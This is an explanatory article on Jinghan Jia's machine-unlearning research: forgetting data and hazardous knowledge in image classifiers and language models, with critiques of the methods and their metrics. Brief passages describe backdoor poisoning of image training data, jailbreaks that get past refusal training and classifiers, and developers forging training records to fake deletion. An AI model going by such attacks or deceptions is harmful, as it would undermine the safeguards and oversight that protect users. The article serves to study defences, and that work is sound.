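# Jinghan Jia's research on machine unlearning for safer language models

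## Who Jinghan Jia is and what unlearning is meant to achieve

Jinghan Jia is a machine-learning researcher who mainly studies machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses the influence of chosen data, or a chosen ability, while keeping the rest. According to Jia's curriculum vitae, Jia earned a degree in computer science from the University of Science and Technology of China and a master's in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Florida, then began doctoral work at Michigan State University in 2021. Jia's adviser there is Sijia Liu, who leads the OPTML (optimization and trustworthy machine learning) group.

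The earliest papers Jia lists, from 2021 and 2022, are about robustness, meaning whether a model still works when someone alters its input slightly or on purpose. Two of them are about systems that reconstruct MRI scans. Jia's first unlearning paper, on deleting training data from a pruned image classifier, came out in 2023, and work on language models followed. On a personal website, Jia lists "Machine Unlearning and AI Alignment" as a single research area. Jia also remained interested in attacks, and several of the later papers are about whether an adversary can recover the removed material.

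In November 2025 the OPTML Group announced that Jia had won a place in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives researchers four months of funding and mentorship for an empirical project in AI safety. It is unclear whether the fellowship has led to a paper. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025), a first-author paper that appeared in December 2025 with Michigan State as Jia's affiliation, concerns safety training rather than unlearning. It found that supervised fine-tuning on safe examples made reasoning models only unevenly safer and also worse at reasoning. In April 2026 Jia took first place in the Fitch H. Beach Award, which Michigan State University's *College recognizes excellence in doctoral research, graduate achievement and research communication* describes as the engineering college's most prestigious research competition. Only doctoral students are eligible, so Jia was still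 in the PhD programme that spring.

### From deleting records to changing models

Unlearning began as a response to privacy rules such as the European right to be forgotten, which lets people demand that a company delete their data. Removing that data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights a little for every example. Whatever the model learned from one person's record is spread across those weights.

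The most direct remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch without the data in question. Researchers call this exact unlearning and judge other methods against it. Approximate unlearning updates the existing model instead, with the goal of getting close to the result of retraining with less computation. The update is usually guided by a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Utility means how well the model still performs on everything outside the forget set.

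Exact unlearning is mostly impractical for large language models. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give several reasons besides cost. Retraining requires the complete original training data. Someone also has to find the documents to leave out, which can be infeasible in such a large corpus. Each new deletion request would also require another full training run.

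American regulators have in some cases ordered a company to destroy a model that it trained on data it had no right to use, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The best-known case concerned a weight-loss app from WW International, whose model was trained on health information the company had collected illegally from children. Liu and colleagues present unlearning as a way to remove the effect of the illegal data without destroying the whole model.

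*Rethinking Machine Unlearning*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is part survey and part argument. Its fourteen authors come from universities and companies, and Jia and Yuanshun Yao, then at ByteDance, are marked as equal contributors. Liu lists the article among five representative publications on trustworthy machine learning. Most of Jia's other papers propose or test particular methods for solving the problem this one lays out.

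### What has to go

Liu and colleagues define unlearning as efficiently removing the influence of specific targets, and the capabilities associated with them, without harming performance on anything else. They divide this definition into four parts.

The target of unlearning may be a set of documents, a kind of behaviour such as toxic language, or a body of knowledge. Erasing its influence means asking which training data led to the unwanted output and which parts of the model now produce it. The second question matters because changing only the responsible weights should do less damage elsewhere, and the WAGLE method, which Jia led, addresses it. Unlearning is effective if the model fails on questions within the scope of the request and answers other questions as before. Efficiency covers computation, memory and access, since many people who want something removed can send prompts to a model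 but cannot change its weights.

Most of the difficulty is in the first part, because a target can be either data or a capability. Removing the influence of data serves copyright and privacy, as when a novelist who never licensed a book to the developer wants that book's influence out of the model. Removing a capability serves safety. For example, a developer who worries that a model could help somebody culture a dangerous virus wants that ability gone, whichever documents it came from.

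These aims can require different things. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget everything related to Harry Potter, whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. Retraining without the novels would not meet that goal, since the model could still learn the plots from fans discussing them online. Exact unlearning can therefore leave the knowledge in place. That result is fair to the novelist, whose own text no longer has any influence, but it doesn't help the developer worried about viruses. With hazardous knowledge, it is also much harder to say what the retrained model would be, because nobody has a list of every document that contributed.

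### The usual objective, and one invented author

Many unlearning methods for language models fit a single formula, which Liu and colleagues call commonly used without claiming that it is the best one:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights and x is a prompt. The loss ℓ grows as the model gives a lower probability to a particular response. The first term averages this loss over the forget set D_f, where y_f is the response the developer wants after unlearning. The second averages it over the retain set D_r, where y is the ordinary answer. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily damage to the retained material counts. When λ is zero, as when no retain set is available, the formula does not penalize damage to the rest of the model.

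The formula does not specify y_f. It can be a refusal such as "I don't know", though a model trained this way may start refusing questions unrelated to the target. It can also be a substitute, as when Eldan and Russinovich replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball", which comes close to teaching the model to make things up. Some methods set no new response and only train the model not to give its old answer.

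TOFU, a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024, illustrates these choices. It consists of questions and answers about fictional authors. A researcher fine-tunes a model on these answers (trains it a little further) and then tries to make it forget some of them. One of the fictional authors is Hina Ameen, a geology writer born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. Liu and colleagues show how Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, answered when asked for the full name of the geology author born there on that date. Before unlearning, it gave Ameen's name. Afterwards, it replied that the name "is not mentioned" and added a non-word, "sierpina".

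The name is gone, which is all the forget term requires. Over-forgetting would show up in other answers. The model might dodge questions about the invented authors it was supposed to remember, about real geologists, or about which country Karachi is in. The retain term is meant to prevent this, including the extreme case of a model that forgets Ameen completely by replying "sierpina" to every prompt. Under-forgetting is harder to detect because a model can withhold the name when asked in the original words but give it when somebody rephrases the question.

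The unlearned model gave a false name, John Smith, for a second invented author. This is compatible with exact unlearning, because a model that had never trained on the author could not know the name and might well guess. To a user, though, it is a hallucination, a false statement that sounds right. Liu and colleagues note that the line between unlearning and hallucination is blurry and ask for better-designed responses, but they do not say which responses would be right.

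Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026) have since criticized this formula in *BLUR*. They argue that adding the two losses often degrades performance, because an update that helps one can hurt the other and a single weight controls the trade-off. They propose putting forgetting first, then preserving as much of the model's utility as that allows. This suits mandatory requests, such as a legal order to delete. It is less clearly right when the target is vague and a little residual knowledge would do no harm.

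### Unlearning as a safety method

Beyond privacy and copyright, Liu and colleagues propose unlearning as an alternative way to align a model, that is, to make it behave as people intend. The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It needs good answers, which often means hiring people. Unlearning can use bad answers, which are cheaper to collect because users report them and red teams (testers who try to provoke harmful output) produce them in bulk. Liu and colleagues do not test this cost argument by comparing the two methods directly. The saving is also partial, since bad examples show a model only what to avoid and somebody still has to supply a retain set.

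A better reason to want unlearning for safety is that other safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Anthropic made this point in July 2026 about its own models, which it trains to refuse harmful requests and surrounds with classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A determined attacker may still get past these defences with a prompt known as a jailbreak. Controlling the knowledge itself would be more robust, and Anthropic had earlier tried filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data.

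For the same reason, Liu and colleagues question methods that leave the weights unchanged and instead add an instruction to the prompt or put a filter around the model. At least one study found that such guardrails match fine-tuning on the usual tests, but Liu and colleagues argue that the result may not be a genuinely unlearned model. They compare it to research on adversarial attacks, where defences that worked on a model's inputs or outputs looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically against them.

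The comparison is reasonable, but it shows less than it seems to. Methods that alter the weights also fail under attack, as Liu and colleagues report. In one case, a model that had unlearned copyrighted text produced it again after only quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits. Some weight-changing methods also just train the model to refuse. When asked how to get revenge on a friend, a model that had unlearned toxic answers replied that it could not assist. Ordinary safety training would have produced the same reply, so the reply alone does not show whether the model has lost anything.

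### How to tell whether it worked

For this reason, Liu and colleagues want claims of success to survive attempts to disprove them. The literature they survey often fell well short of that. Of about twenty lines of work in their overview, one had no test of whether the target was gone, and another had none of whether the rest of the model still worked.

To test forgetting, they first compare the model with a retrained one, which is the old standard. TOFU makes this possible on a small scale. Its writers are fictional, so they were not in any model's original training data, and a copy fine-tuned without Ameen can stand in for a model never trained on the name. This shortcut isn't available for real documents. They then test the model on hard questions inside the scope: paraphrases, questions that reach the forgotten fact through several steps, jailbreaks, and questions in other languages,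 since unlearning from English examples does not reliably carry over into translation. The forgetting should also last through further fine-tuning, which can bring old behaviour back.

Evaluators should also test utility on hard cases, because general language tests will miss damage to knowledge close to the target. After removing economics, for example, they should check econometrics. Liu and colleagues recommend plotting forgetting against utility as a curve, because a single score can hide a poor trade-off between them. For efficiency, they suggest measuring memory as well as computing time, and checking how a method performs as the forget set grows.

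They acknowledge how little certainty all this gives. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. It would be a natural check when retraining is impossible, but on large language models the best current versions have trouble telling members from non-members. Training records may not prove that data was removed either. In a data forging attack, a developer replaces the batches of examples in the record with different ones that lead to nearly the same weights, and can then claim that the deleted examples played no part without changing the model. Later work suggests that forged records may leave detectable errors, but the question is still under study.

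Certified unlearning would replace such tests with a mathematical bound on how far the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. Existing guarantees draw on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a result. Liu and colleagues say these methods generally work only on smaller models and require training from scratch, and they leave certification for large language models as an open problem.

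## Removing training data from a pruned image classifier

Small image classifiers are useful for studying unlearning because they are practical to retrain, which lets researchers compare an approximate method with the exact result. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to test whether unlearning works better on a network with fewer active weights. Most of its experiments use ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

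They started from four existing methods. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone relies on neural networks' tendency to forget data they are no longer trained on. Gradient ascent reverses training by raising the loss on the forget set. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, scaled by an estimate of how much performance on the retained data depends on each weight. Influence unlearning uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forgotten examples.

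### Prune first, then unlearn

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero and keeps them there. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. The procedure is to train a model on all the data, prune it to a chosen sparsity, often 95%, and run an ordinary unlearning method on the remaining weights. In *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*, a talk about the paper, Liu gives the intuition that pruning leaves fewer weights to modify.

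The choice of pruning method matters because, if the deleted images helped determine which weights survived, some of their influence remains in the pattern of zeros. Jia and colleagues therefore wanted a method that depends as little as possible on the forget set, while also preserving test accuracy and running quickly.

Iterative magnitude pruning, the usual way to get the most accurate sparse model, is poorly suited to these aims. It is slow because it alternates training and pruning over many rounds, and the forget set influences every round. In the experiments, it gave the best test accuracy but did not help unlearning, and the forgetting scores got worse as sparsity increased. Unlearning did improve with SynFlow, which prunes before training without using any data, and with one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the trained model's smallest weights in a single step. Jia and colleagues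 made the one-shot method their default because it requires the least computation and generally came closer than SynFlow to matching retraining. However, it still depends on the forget set, since the model has already trained on those images before it is pruned.

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) object that Jia and colleagues never update the pattern of zeros after a deletion. They pruned one ResNet-18 using all the training data and another using 95% of it, removing 60% of the weights each time. Only about 58% of the pruned positions matched. The objection is sound in principle, but the 58% match is weak evidence for it. Two patterns that each removed a random 60% of the weights would also share about 60% of their pruned positions, so the mismatch could come from randomness in training. Xiao and colleagues also used iterative pruning, which Jia and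 colleagues had already advised against. They propose switching the pruned weights back on, unlearning on the full network and pruning it again.

### A penalty that fades

Jia and colleagues also developed a method that needs no separate pruning step. It fine-tunes the original model on the retain set while penalizing large weights:

$$\theta_u=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta;D_r)+\gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

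Here L is the ordinary loss on the retain set D_r, and the L1 norm ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero, while the loss counteracts this for weights that help classify the retained images. A weight that mattered mainly for the deleted images has little effect on this loss, so it should shrink. The model does not become strictly sparse, because no step sets small weights to exactly zero.

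Test accuracy depends on how the penalty's strength, γ, changes during unlearning. When Jia and colleagues held γ constant while unlearning a random tenth of the data, test accuracy fell to 87.30%, compared with 94.42% for a retrained model. Starting low and raising γ gave 90.63%. Starting high and steadily lowering it gave 91.26% and also came closest to retraining on both measures of forgetting. A decreasing penalty can remove weights early and leave the remaining epochs (passes through the data) for recovering accuracy.

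### What the proposition proves

The theoretical case for pruning rests on a result about gradient ascent. Training consists of many small steps, and gradient ascent unlearns an example by adding back the step that the example caused. This leaves an error, because the example also changed the point from which every later step started. Anvith Thudi and colleagues had already bounded this error for an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues extended the bound to a pruned one in their Proposition 2:

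$$e(m)=\mathcal{O}\big(\eta^{2}\,t\,\lVert m\odot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert_2\;\sigma(m)\big)$$

The error e(m) is the distance between the weights of the gradient-ascent model and those of a retrained model after one data point is removed. The mask m has a one for each surviving weight and a zero for each pruned weight. The learning rate η is the size of each training step, t is the number of steps, and θ₀ and θ_t are the weights before and after training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so pruned weights don't count toward the distance. σ(m) is the largest singular value of the Hessian among the surviving weights, which measures how sharply the loss curves.

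Pruning more weights reduces the bound. If every weight had moved equally far during training, keeping 5% of them would cut the distance term to √0.05, or about 22%, of its original size. The curvature term cannot grow, because it is a maximum over fewer weights.

Liu called this a "provable guarantee" in a talk, which is too strong. The result is an upper limit on an error, and lowering that limit does not show that the error itself fell. The proof drops terms with higher powers of the learning rate. It also assumes a mask fixed in advance, whereas one-shot pruning chooses the mask after training. A pruned network also follows a different path during training, so its surviving weights may move further than they would have in the full network.

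Distance between weights is also a poor measure of forgetting. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that nobody knows how small the distance should be. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can compute the same function but be far apart in weight space. Even retraining twice on the same data gives different weights.

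The proposition also covers just one method and one data point. It does not apply to fine-tuning, which gained the most from pruning in the experiments, or to the removal of a class of 5,000 images. The L1 method has no provable guarantee either, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, so the work does not amount to certified unlearning.

### Forgetting one class

In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at a time. They used four measures to compare each method with retraining: error on the forget set, a membership inference score, accuracy on the retain set, and accuracy on test images from the other nine classes. The average gap below is the mean difference from retraining across these measures, in percentage points.

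| Method | Error on forgotten class, dense model | Error on forgotten class, 95% sparse | Average gap, dense model | Average gap, 95% sparse | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 | 0 | 43.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.53% | 73.64% | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.08% | 98.09% | 7.12 | 6.41 | 0.33 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.93% | 94.83% | 5.32 | 1.98 | 38.91 |
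| Influence unlearning | 87.82% | 99.47% | 5.41 | 1.10 | 3.25 |

Fine-tuning barely works on a dense (unpruned) model, which still recognizes more than three quarters of the images in the class it was supposed to forget. Pruning reduces this to about 26%, but a retrained model recognizes none of them. The average gap from the retrained model across four metrics is (77.47 + 25.00 + 0.13 + 0.52)/4 = 25.78 for the dense model and (26.36 + 16.98 + 0.12 + 2.52)/4 = 11.50 for the pruned model.

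These two averages use different reference models. Jia and colleagues compare each sparse model with a sparse retrained model, whose test accuracy is 91.80%, three points below the dense retrained model's 94.83%. The fine-tuned sparse model scores 94.32%, which is 2.52 points higher than its reference, but the difference still counts as a gap. Its average gap from the dense retrained model would be about 11.0, almost the same.

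The choice matters more for gradient ascent. Pruning lowered its accuracy on the retained images from 92.60% to 87.74%, and its test accuracy from 86.64% to 82.58%. Measured against the dense retrained model, its average gap would be 7.17, slightly worse than the 7.12 without pruning. So gradient ascent, the only method the proposition covers, shows no overall improvement on this comparison.

The abstract highlights a "77% unlearning efficacy gain" for fine-tuning. That figure comes from the L1 method, which reached 100.00% error on the forgotten class, 77.47 percentage points above dense fine-tuning. Pruning the model before fine-tuning added only 51 points. Dense fine-tuning is also the weakest of the four baselines. Influence unlearning reached 87.82% on the dense model in about the same time.

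Pruning helped less on some other networks. It raised error on the forgotten class from 28.00% to 34.94% for VGG-16 and from 49.76% to 57.84% for ResNet-50. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, the error rose from 15.00% to 46.39%. The L1 method was more consistent, with errors of 93.11% on CIFAR-100, 96.46% with ResNet-50 and 98.80% with a Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network. Plain fine-tuning reached only 8.56% on the Swin Transformer.

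Even 100% error on a forgotten class does not prove that the information is gone. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning a whole network on the retained classes left about 48% accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class. Changing only the final layer, which turns internal features into class labels, reduced that accuracy to zero. The layers that had learned to recognize the class were unchanged, and the model had only stopped assigning its label.

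### Forgetting random examples

The target is different when the forget set is a random 10% of the training images. A retrained model is not trained on these images, but it is trained on thousands like them, so its error on them is only 5.41%, close to its 5.58% error on the test set. An unlearned model that got all of them wrong would be less like the retrained one, and its unusual mistakes could reveal which images somebody had asked to delete. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues call this overforgetting in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024).

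By this standard the L1 method does very well on forgetting. Its error on the forget set was 5.35%, and it took 2.53 minutes, compared with 42.15 for retraining. But accuracy fell from 94.42% to 91.26% on test images and from 100% to 97.39% on retained ones. Whether a loss of about three points is acceptable depends on how often requests arrive and how much a full retraining would cost.

Forgetting was harder on CIFAR-100. A retrained dense model got 24.76% of the images to be forgotten wrong, while plain fine-tuning got only 0.78% wrong, so it had hardly forgotten anything. Pruning before fine-tuning raised this to 8.37%, still far from the 27.64% of the retrained sparse model. The L1 method reached 20.77%.

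The membership inference score also needs to be compared with retraining. Jia and colleagues trained an attack to tell retained images from test images by how confident the model was about them, then counted how many forgotten images the attack labelled as never used in training. The retrained CIFAR-10 model never saw the forgotten images, so the correct score is 100%, but it scored only 13.12%. The L1 method's 12.71% is close to that, but on a test that mislabels most of the forgotten images even for the retrained model. Xiao and colleagues later found that adding or removing a few examples in the attack's own training data could move some such scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

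### Removing a backdoor

The paper's most direct safety use is repairing a model after a backdoor attack, in which an adversary adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a chosen wrong label. The trained model behaves normally on images without the patch but gives the adversary's label to new images that contain it.

Jia and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in this way, treated them as the forget set, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Before unlearning, the backdoor worked every time, no matter how heavily they had pruned the model. Fine-tuning made it work less often with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and the improvement was much larger once sparsity reached 90%. The L1 method also removed the backdoor's effect from a dense model.

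Here, matching a retrained model is also the safe outcome, because a model that never saw the poisoned images would not have learned to react to the patch. Finding those images may be the harder part in practice, because the method needs a clean retain set and an adversary will not reveal which images are poisoned.

### Stronger attacks and harder forget sets

Other researchers have mostly tested the L1 method rather than the method that prunes first. Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether the L1 method protects individual images. Most earlier membership tests applied a single rule to every image, although some images are much easier to identify than others. They built a separate test for each image. For each one, they gathered 128 models that had trained on it and then unlearned it, and 128 that had never trained on it. They compared the two groups' confidence in the correct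 label, then checked which group a new model resembled more.

Without unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the L1 method, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, among the best results of any method tested. The attack tailored to each image beat guessing by a margin two to three times larger. Few real adversaries could train as many models as that attack requires, but it shows that the unlearned models still carried information that the weaker attack did not detect. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so the L1 method remained one of the better ones.

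Unlearning also affected the privacy of people who had not asked for their images to be removed. Using their own membership test, Jia and colleagues had found that pruned models leaked less information about the retained images. But Hayes and colleagues found that the L1 method made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data. They suggest that the extra training on those images leads the model to overfit them.

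Random forget sets may also be unusually easy to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues tested a forget set that mixed images the model had barely memorized with images it classified correctly only because they were in its training data. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched a retrained model's accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images. On CIFAR-10, the L1 method scored 0.794 and plain fine-tuning 0.849, though the error ranges overlap. On CIFAR-100, the L1 method was clearly ahead, 0.824 to 0.734. Splitting the forget set by degree of memorization and unlearning each part in turn raised the L1 method's score to 0.900 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on CIFAR-100.

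*Challenging Forgets* (2024) tested forget sets chosen to be as difficult as possible. On one of them, the L1 method matched retraining on the forgotten images but lost 6.54 points of test accuracy. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the L1 method takes longer to forget images whose higher privacy scores mark them as harder to unlearn. Users may ask to delete hard images as well as easy ones, so a fixed number of epochs will forget some users' images more thoroughly than others'.

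Forgetting is especially difficult when the target closely resembles something the model should keep. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), the task was to forget aquarium fish while still recognizing other fish. Fine-tuning and sparsity-based methods preserved accuracy on the retained images but failed to erase the target. This is a clear failure if the aim is to remove an ability, but less clearly so if the aim is to remove data, because retrained models in the same work often still recognized the forgotten images.

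Jia and colleagues worked mainly with images and left open whether their methods would help with language models.

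## Removing knowledge from a language model

A developer who fine-tunes a language model to unlearn something has to choose a loss to minimize, an optimizer (the rule that turns the loss's gradient into weight changes) and a set of weights to change. Jia has worked on all three. In *SOUL*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared optimizers, and in *WAGLE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that matter most to unlearning. Both papers build on three existing forget losses.

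### GradDiff, PO and NPO

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, makes the old answer less likely by raising the ordinary training loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Without the retain term, it is plain gradient ascent. Because the forget loss keeps growing as the answer's probability approaches zero, training keeps changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer, which can damage unrelated abilities.

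Preference optimization (PO) trains the model to answer questions about the knowledge being removed with a refusal such as "I'm not sure." Its loss cannot fall below zero, which makes training more stable. But PO does not directly lower the probability of the old answer.

NPO, or negative preference optimization, adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. It uses only the worse ones, which here are the answers to forget:

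$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the old answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The setting β controls how quickly the push fades as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the push is about 2% as strong as at the start. GradDiff would still be pushing at full strength.

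### Turning one influence update into many

Influence unlearning, one of the baselines in the image experiments, makes a single update. It treats every training example as having a weight of one in the loss, and asks how the trained model would shift if the weights of the forgotten examples dropped to zero. A first-order approximation of that shift gives the first formula below. The second is a step of Newton's method, a standard way to minimize a function using its curvature:

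$$\theta_u=\theta_o+H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta_o;D_f)\qquad\qquad\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t H_t^{-1}g_t$$

Here θ_o is the original trained model, H is the Hessian, g_t is the gradient and η_t is the learning rate. Both formulas multiply a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which shortens the step in directions where the loss curves sharply. The signs differ because influence unlearning increases the loss on the forget set, while Newton's method minimizes a loss.

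The single step relies on rough approximations, both of the shift and of the inverse Hessian. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten authors only from 85.25% to 84.25%. Jia and colleagues expected that many smaller steps would do better, because each one starts from an updated model. A full Hessian for seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so their method, SOUL (second-order unlearning), uses Sophia, an optimizer that keeps one curvature estimate per weight:

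$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}\pm\eta_t\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t,\epsilon\}},\,1\right)$$

At each step, SOUL updates m_t, a running average of the gradient, and h_t, a running average of the estimated curvature. It divides m_t by γ times h_t, or by the small number ε if that is larger. It then clips the result to between −1 and 1, so no weight moves further than the learning rate. With GradDiff, SOUL uses gradient ascent on forget data and descent on retain data. With PO, it uses descent on both, because the goal on forget data is to make a refusal more likely.

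### The test on invented authors

The main experiment used LLaMA2-7B-chat, already fine-tuned on TOFU, and a forget set of 400 questions and answers about 20 authors. Jia and colleagues compared SOUL with AdamW, a standard optimizer that does not estimate curvature. They used a separate language model to compare the meanings of answers, and counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the true answer than to any wrong alternative.

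| Objective | Optimizer | Accuracy, forgotten authors | Accuracy, retained authors | Membership score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 85.25% | 85.75% | 0.7894 | – |
| GradDiff | AdamW | 72.75% | 76.50% | 0.7627 | 30 |
| GradDiff | SOUL | 10.25% | 72.25% | 0.2156 | 30 |
| PO | AdamW | 37.00% | 82.75% | 0.7911 | 30 |
| PO | SOUL | 28.75% | 82.75% | 0.7877 | 31 |
| NPO | AdamW | 16.00% | 80.75% | 0.3062 | 32 |
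| NPO | SOUL | 16.00% | 81.25% | 0.2274 | 35 |

SOUL improved GradDiff greatly and PO moderately. With NPO, accuracy on the forgotten authors did not change, but accuracy on real authors rose from 85% to 89%. SOUL added little running time because it estimates curvature by squaring the gradient, which the optimizer already computes.

The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. When Jia and colleagues tried to make LLaMA2-7B less toxic, SOUL with PO cut the average toxicity score on one test set from 0.0790 to 0.0443. With GradDiff, SOUL left that score almost unchanged and slightly raised the score on a second test set.

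### What the scores reward

The GradDiff result looks much worse in the model's answers. When asked about a book by one of the forgotten authors, the model trained with SOUL and GradDiff printed a string of brackets. When asked to name a retained author born in Baku, it began a normal sentence and then printed brackets again. The model trained with SOUL and PO refused to answer the first question and answered the second correctly. The models trained with NPO, using either optimizer, produced nonsense about forgotten authors but named the author from Baku.

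SOUL with GradDiff nevertheless received a perfect 1.00 for "forget quality". TOFU originally defined this score as how closely the unlearned model resembles one retrained without the forgotten authors. Jia and colleagues instead measure how clearly a statistical test separates the model's behaviour on forgotten authors from its behaviour on retained ones. A retrained model should do well on this measure because it was trained on only the retained authors, but so does a model that prints brackets. GradDiff scores far lower under the original definition. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues found in *BLUR* that, on a smaller model, it scored below 10⁻²⁰⁰ when forgetting the same share of authors, whereas a retrained model scores 1.

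The membership score is also hard to interpret. It measures how well an attack can distinguish the forgotten text from text outside the training set, with 0.5 meaning chance. Jia and colleagues treat lower as better, so 0.2156 is the best result in the table. But an attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.7844, close to the 0.7894 scored against the original model. This suggests that the forgotten text may still be recognizable, now because the model assigns it unusually low probability.

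That inference is uncertain because the forgotten texts concern invented authors, while the comparison texts concern real authors and world facts. The real material probably appeared in the model's original training data. A model never trained on TOFU might therefore also assign lower probability to the texts about invented authors and score below 0.5. The right target is a retrained model's score, which *SOUL* does not report.

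MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, includes a model retrained without the text to be forgotten, which scores 0 on the benchmark's measure of privacy leakage. For the news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues report a score of −99.8 before unlearning and 109.4 after NPO, so NPO overshot 0 by more than the original model fell short of it.

PO has the opposite problem. Its membership score stays near 0.79 with either optimizer, because training a model to refuse does not make the old answer much less probable. A refusal is the most sensible reply a user gets in this experiment, but it may offer very little to someone who wanted their data removed.

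### How much of SOUL's gain comes from curvature

Jia and colleagues credit second-order optimization for the improvement, but their published settings raise doubts about that. They use the squared gradient as the curvature estimate, multiply it by γ = 0.04, and divide the gradient by the result or by ε = 0.00001, whichever is larger. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.01, its square is 0.0001, and multiplying by γ gives 0.000004. This is smaller than ε, so the gradient is divided by 0.00001, which gives 1,000. Clipping reduces this to 1, so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate.

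The same thing happens for any steady gradient between 0.00001 and 25. Below that range, the divisor is always ε, so the step is proportional to the average gradient. The curvature estimate has no effect in either case. For gradients of ordinary size, it can matter only when they fluctuate so much that they nearly cancel out in the running average.

If the released code follows these settings, SOUL mostly takes fixed-size steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. It could still make a model forget more than AdamW does. AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical size, so it takes small steps where the gradient fluctuates, while SOUL would often take a full step there. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and the experiments described here don't test it. A direct test would replace the curvature estimate with a constant and check whether the gain disappears.

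The published comparison cannot settle the question, because Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the retain weight λ separately for each method. With GradDiff, λ was 0.3 for AdamW and 2 for SOUL.

### Choosing which weights to change

The earlier work on image classifiers found that pruning a model first made approximate unlearning more accurate. Pruning ranks weights by their importance to the whole model, regardless of what the model should forget. WAGLE (weight attribution-guided LLM unlearning) instead ranks them by their effect on the forget loss, while accounting for the need to preserve the model's other abilities.

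The derivation starts by scaling one weight up or down slightly. The other weights then readjust to keep the retain loss as low as possible, and the score is the resulting change in the forget loss. Calculating the readjustment exactly would again require inverting a Hessian. Jia and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the retain loss has the same curvature γ for every weight and no interactions between weights. Dropping the smallest terms leaves:

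$$S_i\;\propto\;\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial\theta_i}\;-\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{\partial \ell_r}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial\theta_i}$$

The first term estimates how much the forget loss changes when weight θ_i is rescaled. The second corrects for the readjustment needed to protect the retain loss.

γ, which is unrelated to Sophia's γ, ranged from 10⁻⁶ on TOFU and WMDP to 10⁶ on the toxicity task. The smallest value multiplies the second term by a million, so that it probably far outweighs the first, while the largest reduces it almost to zero. Jia and colleagues choose a small γ when the retain set resembles the model's training data and a large one when it doesn't, but they acknowledge that there is still no precise estimate.

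WAGLE trains only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value and leaves the rest unchanged. Calculating the scores took about four minutes, compared with 30 for the unlearning itself. The method worked best when it trained between 80% and 95% of the weights, so it is better understood as protecting a small share of the weights than as finding a small set that stores the knowledge.

On TOFU, Jia and colleagues averaged four measures of forgetting into an efficacy score and six measures of retained ability into a utility score. These are the results with NPO:

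| Weights updated | Efficacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| All (dense model) | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| Random selection | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| Selected by magnitude | 0.267 | 0.896 |
| LoRA | 0.940 | 0.680 |
| WAGLE | 0.960 | 0.619 |

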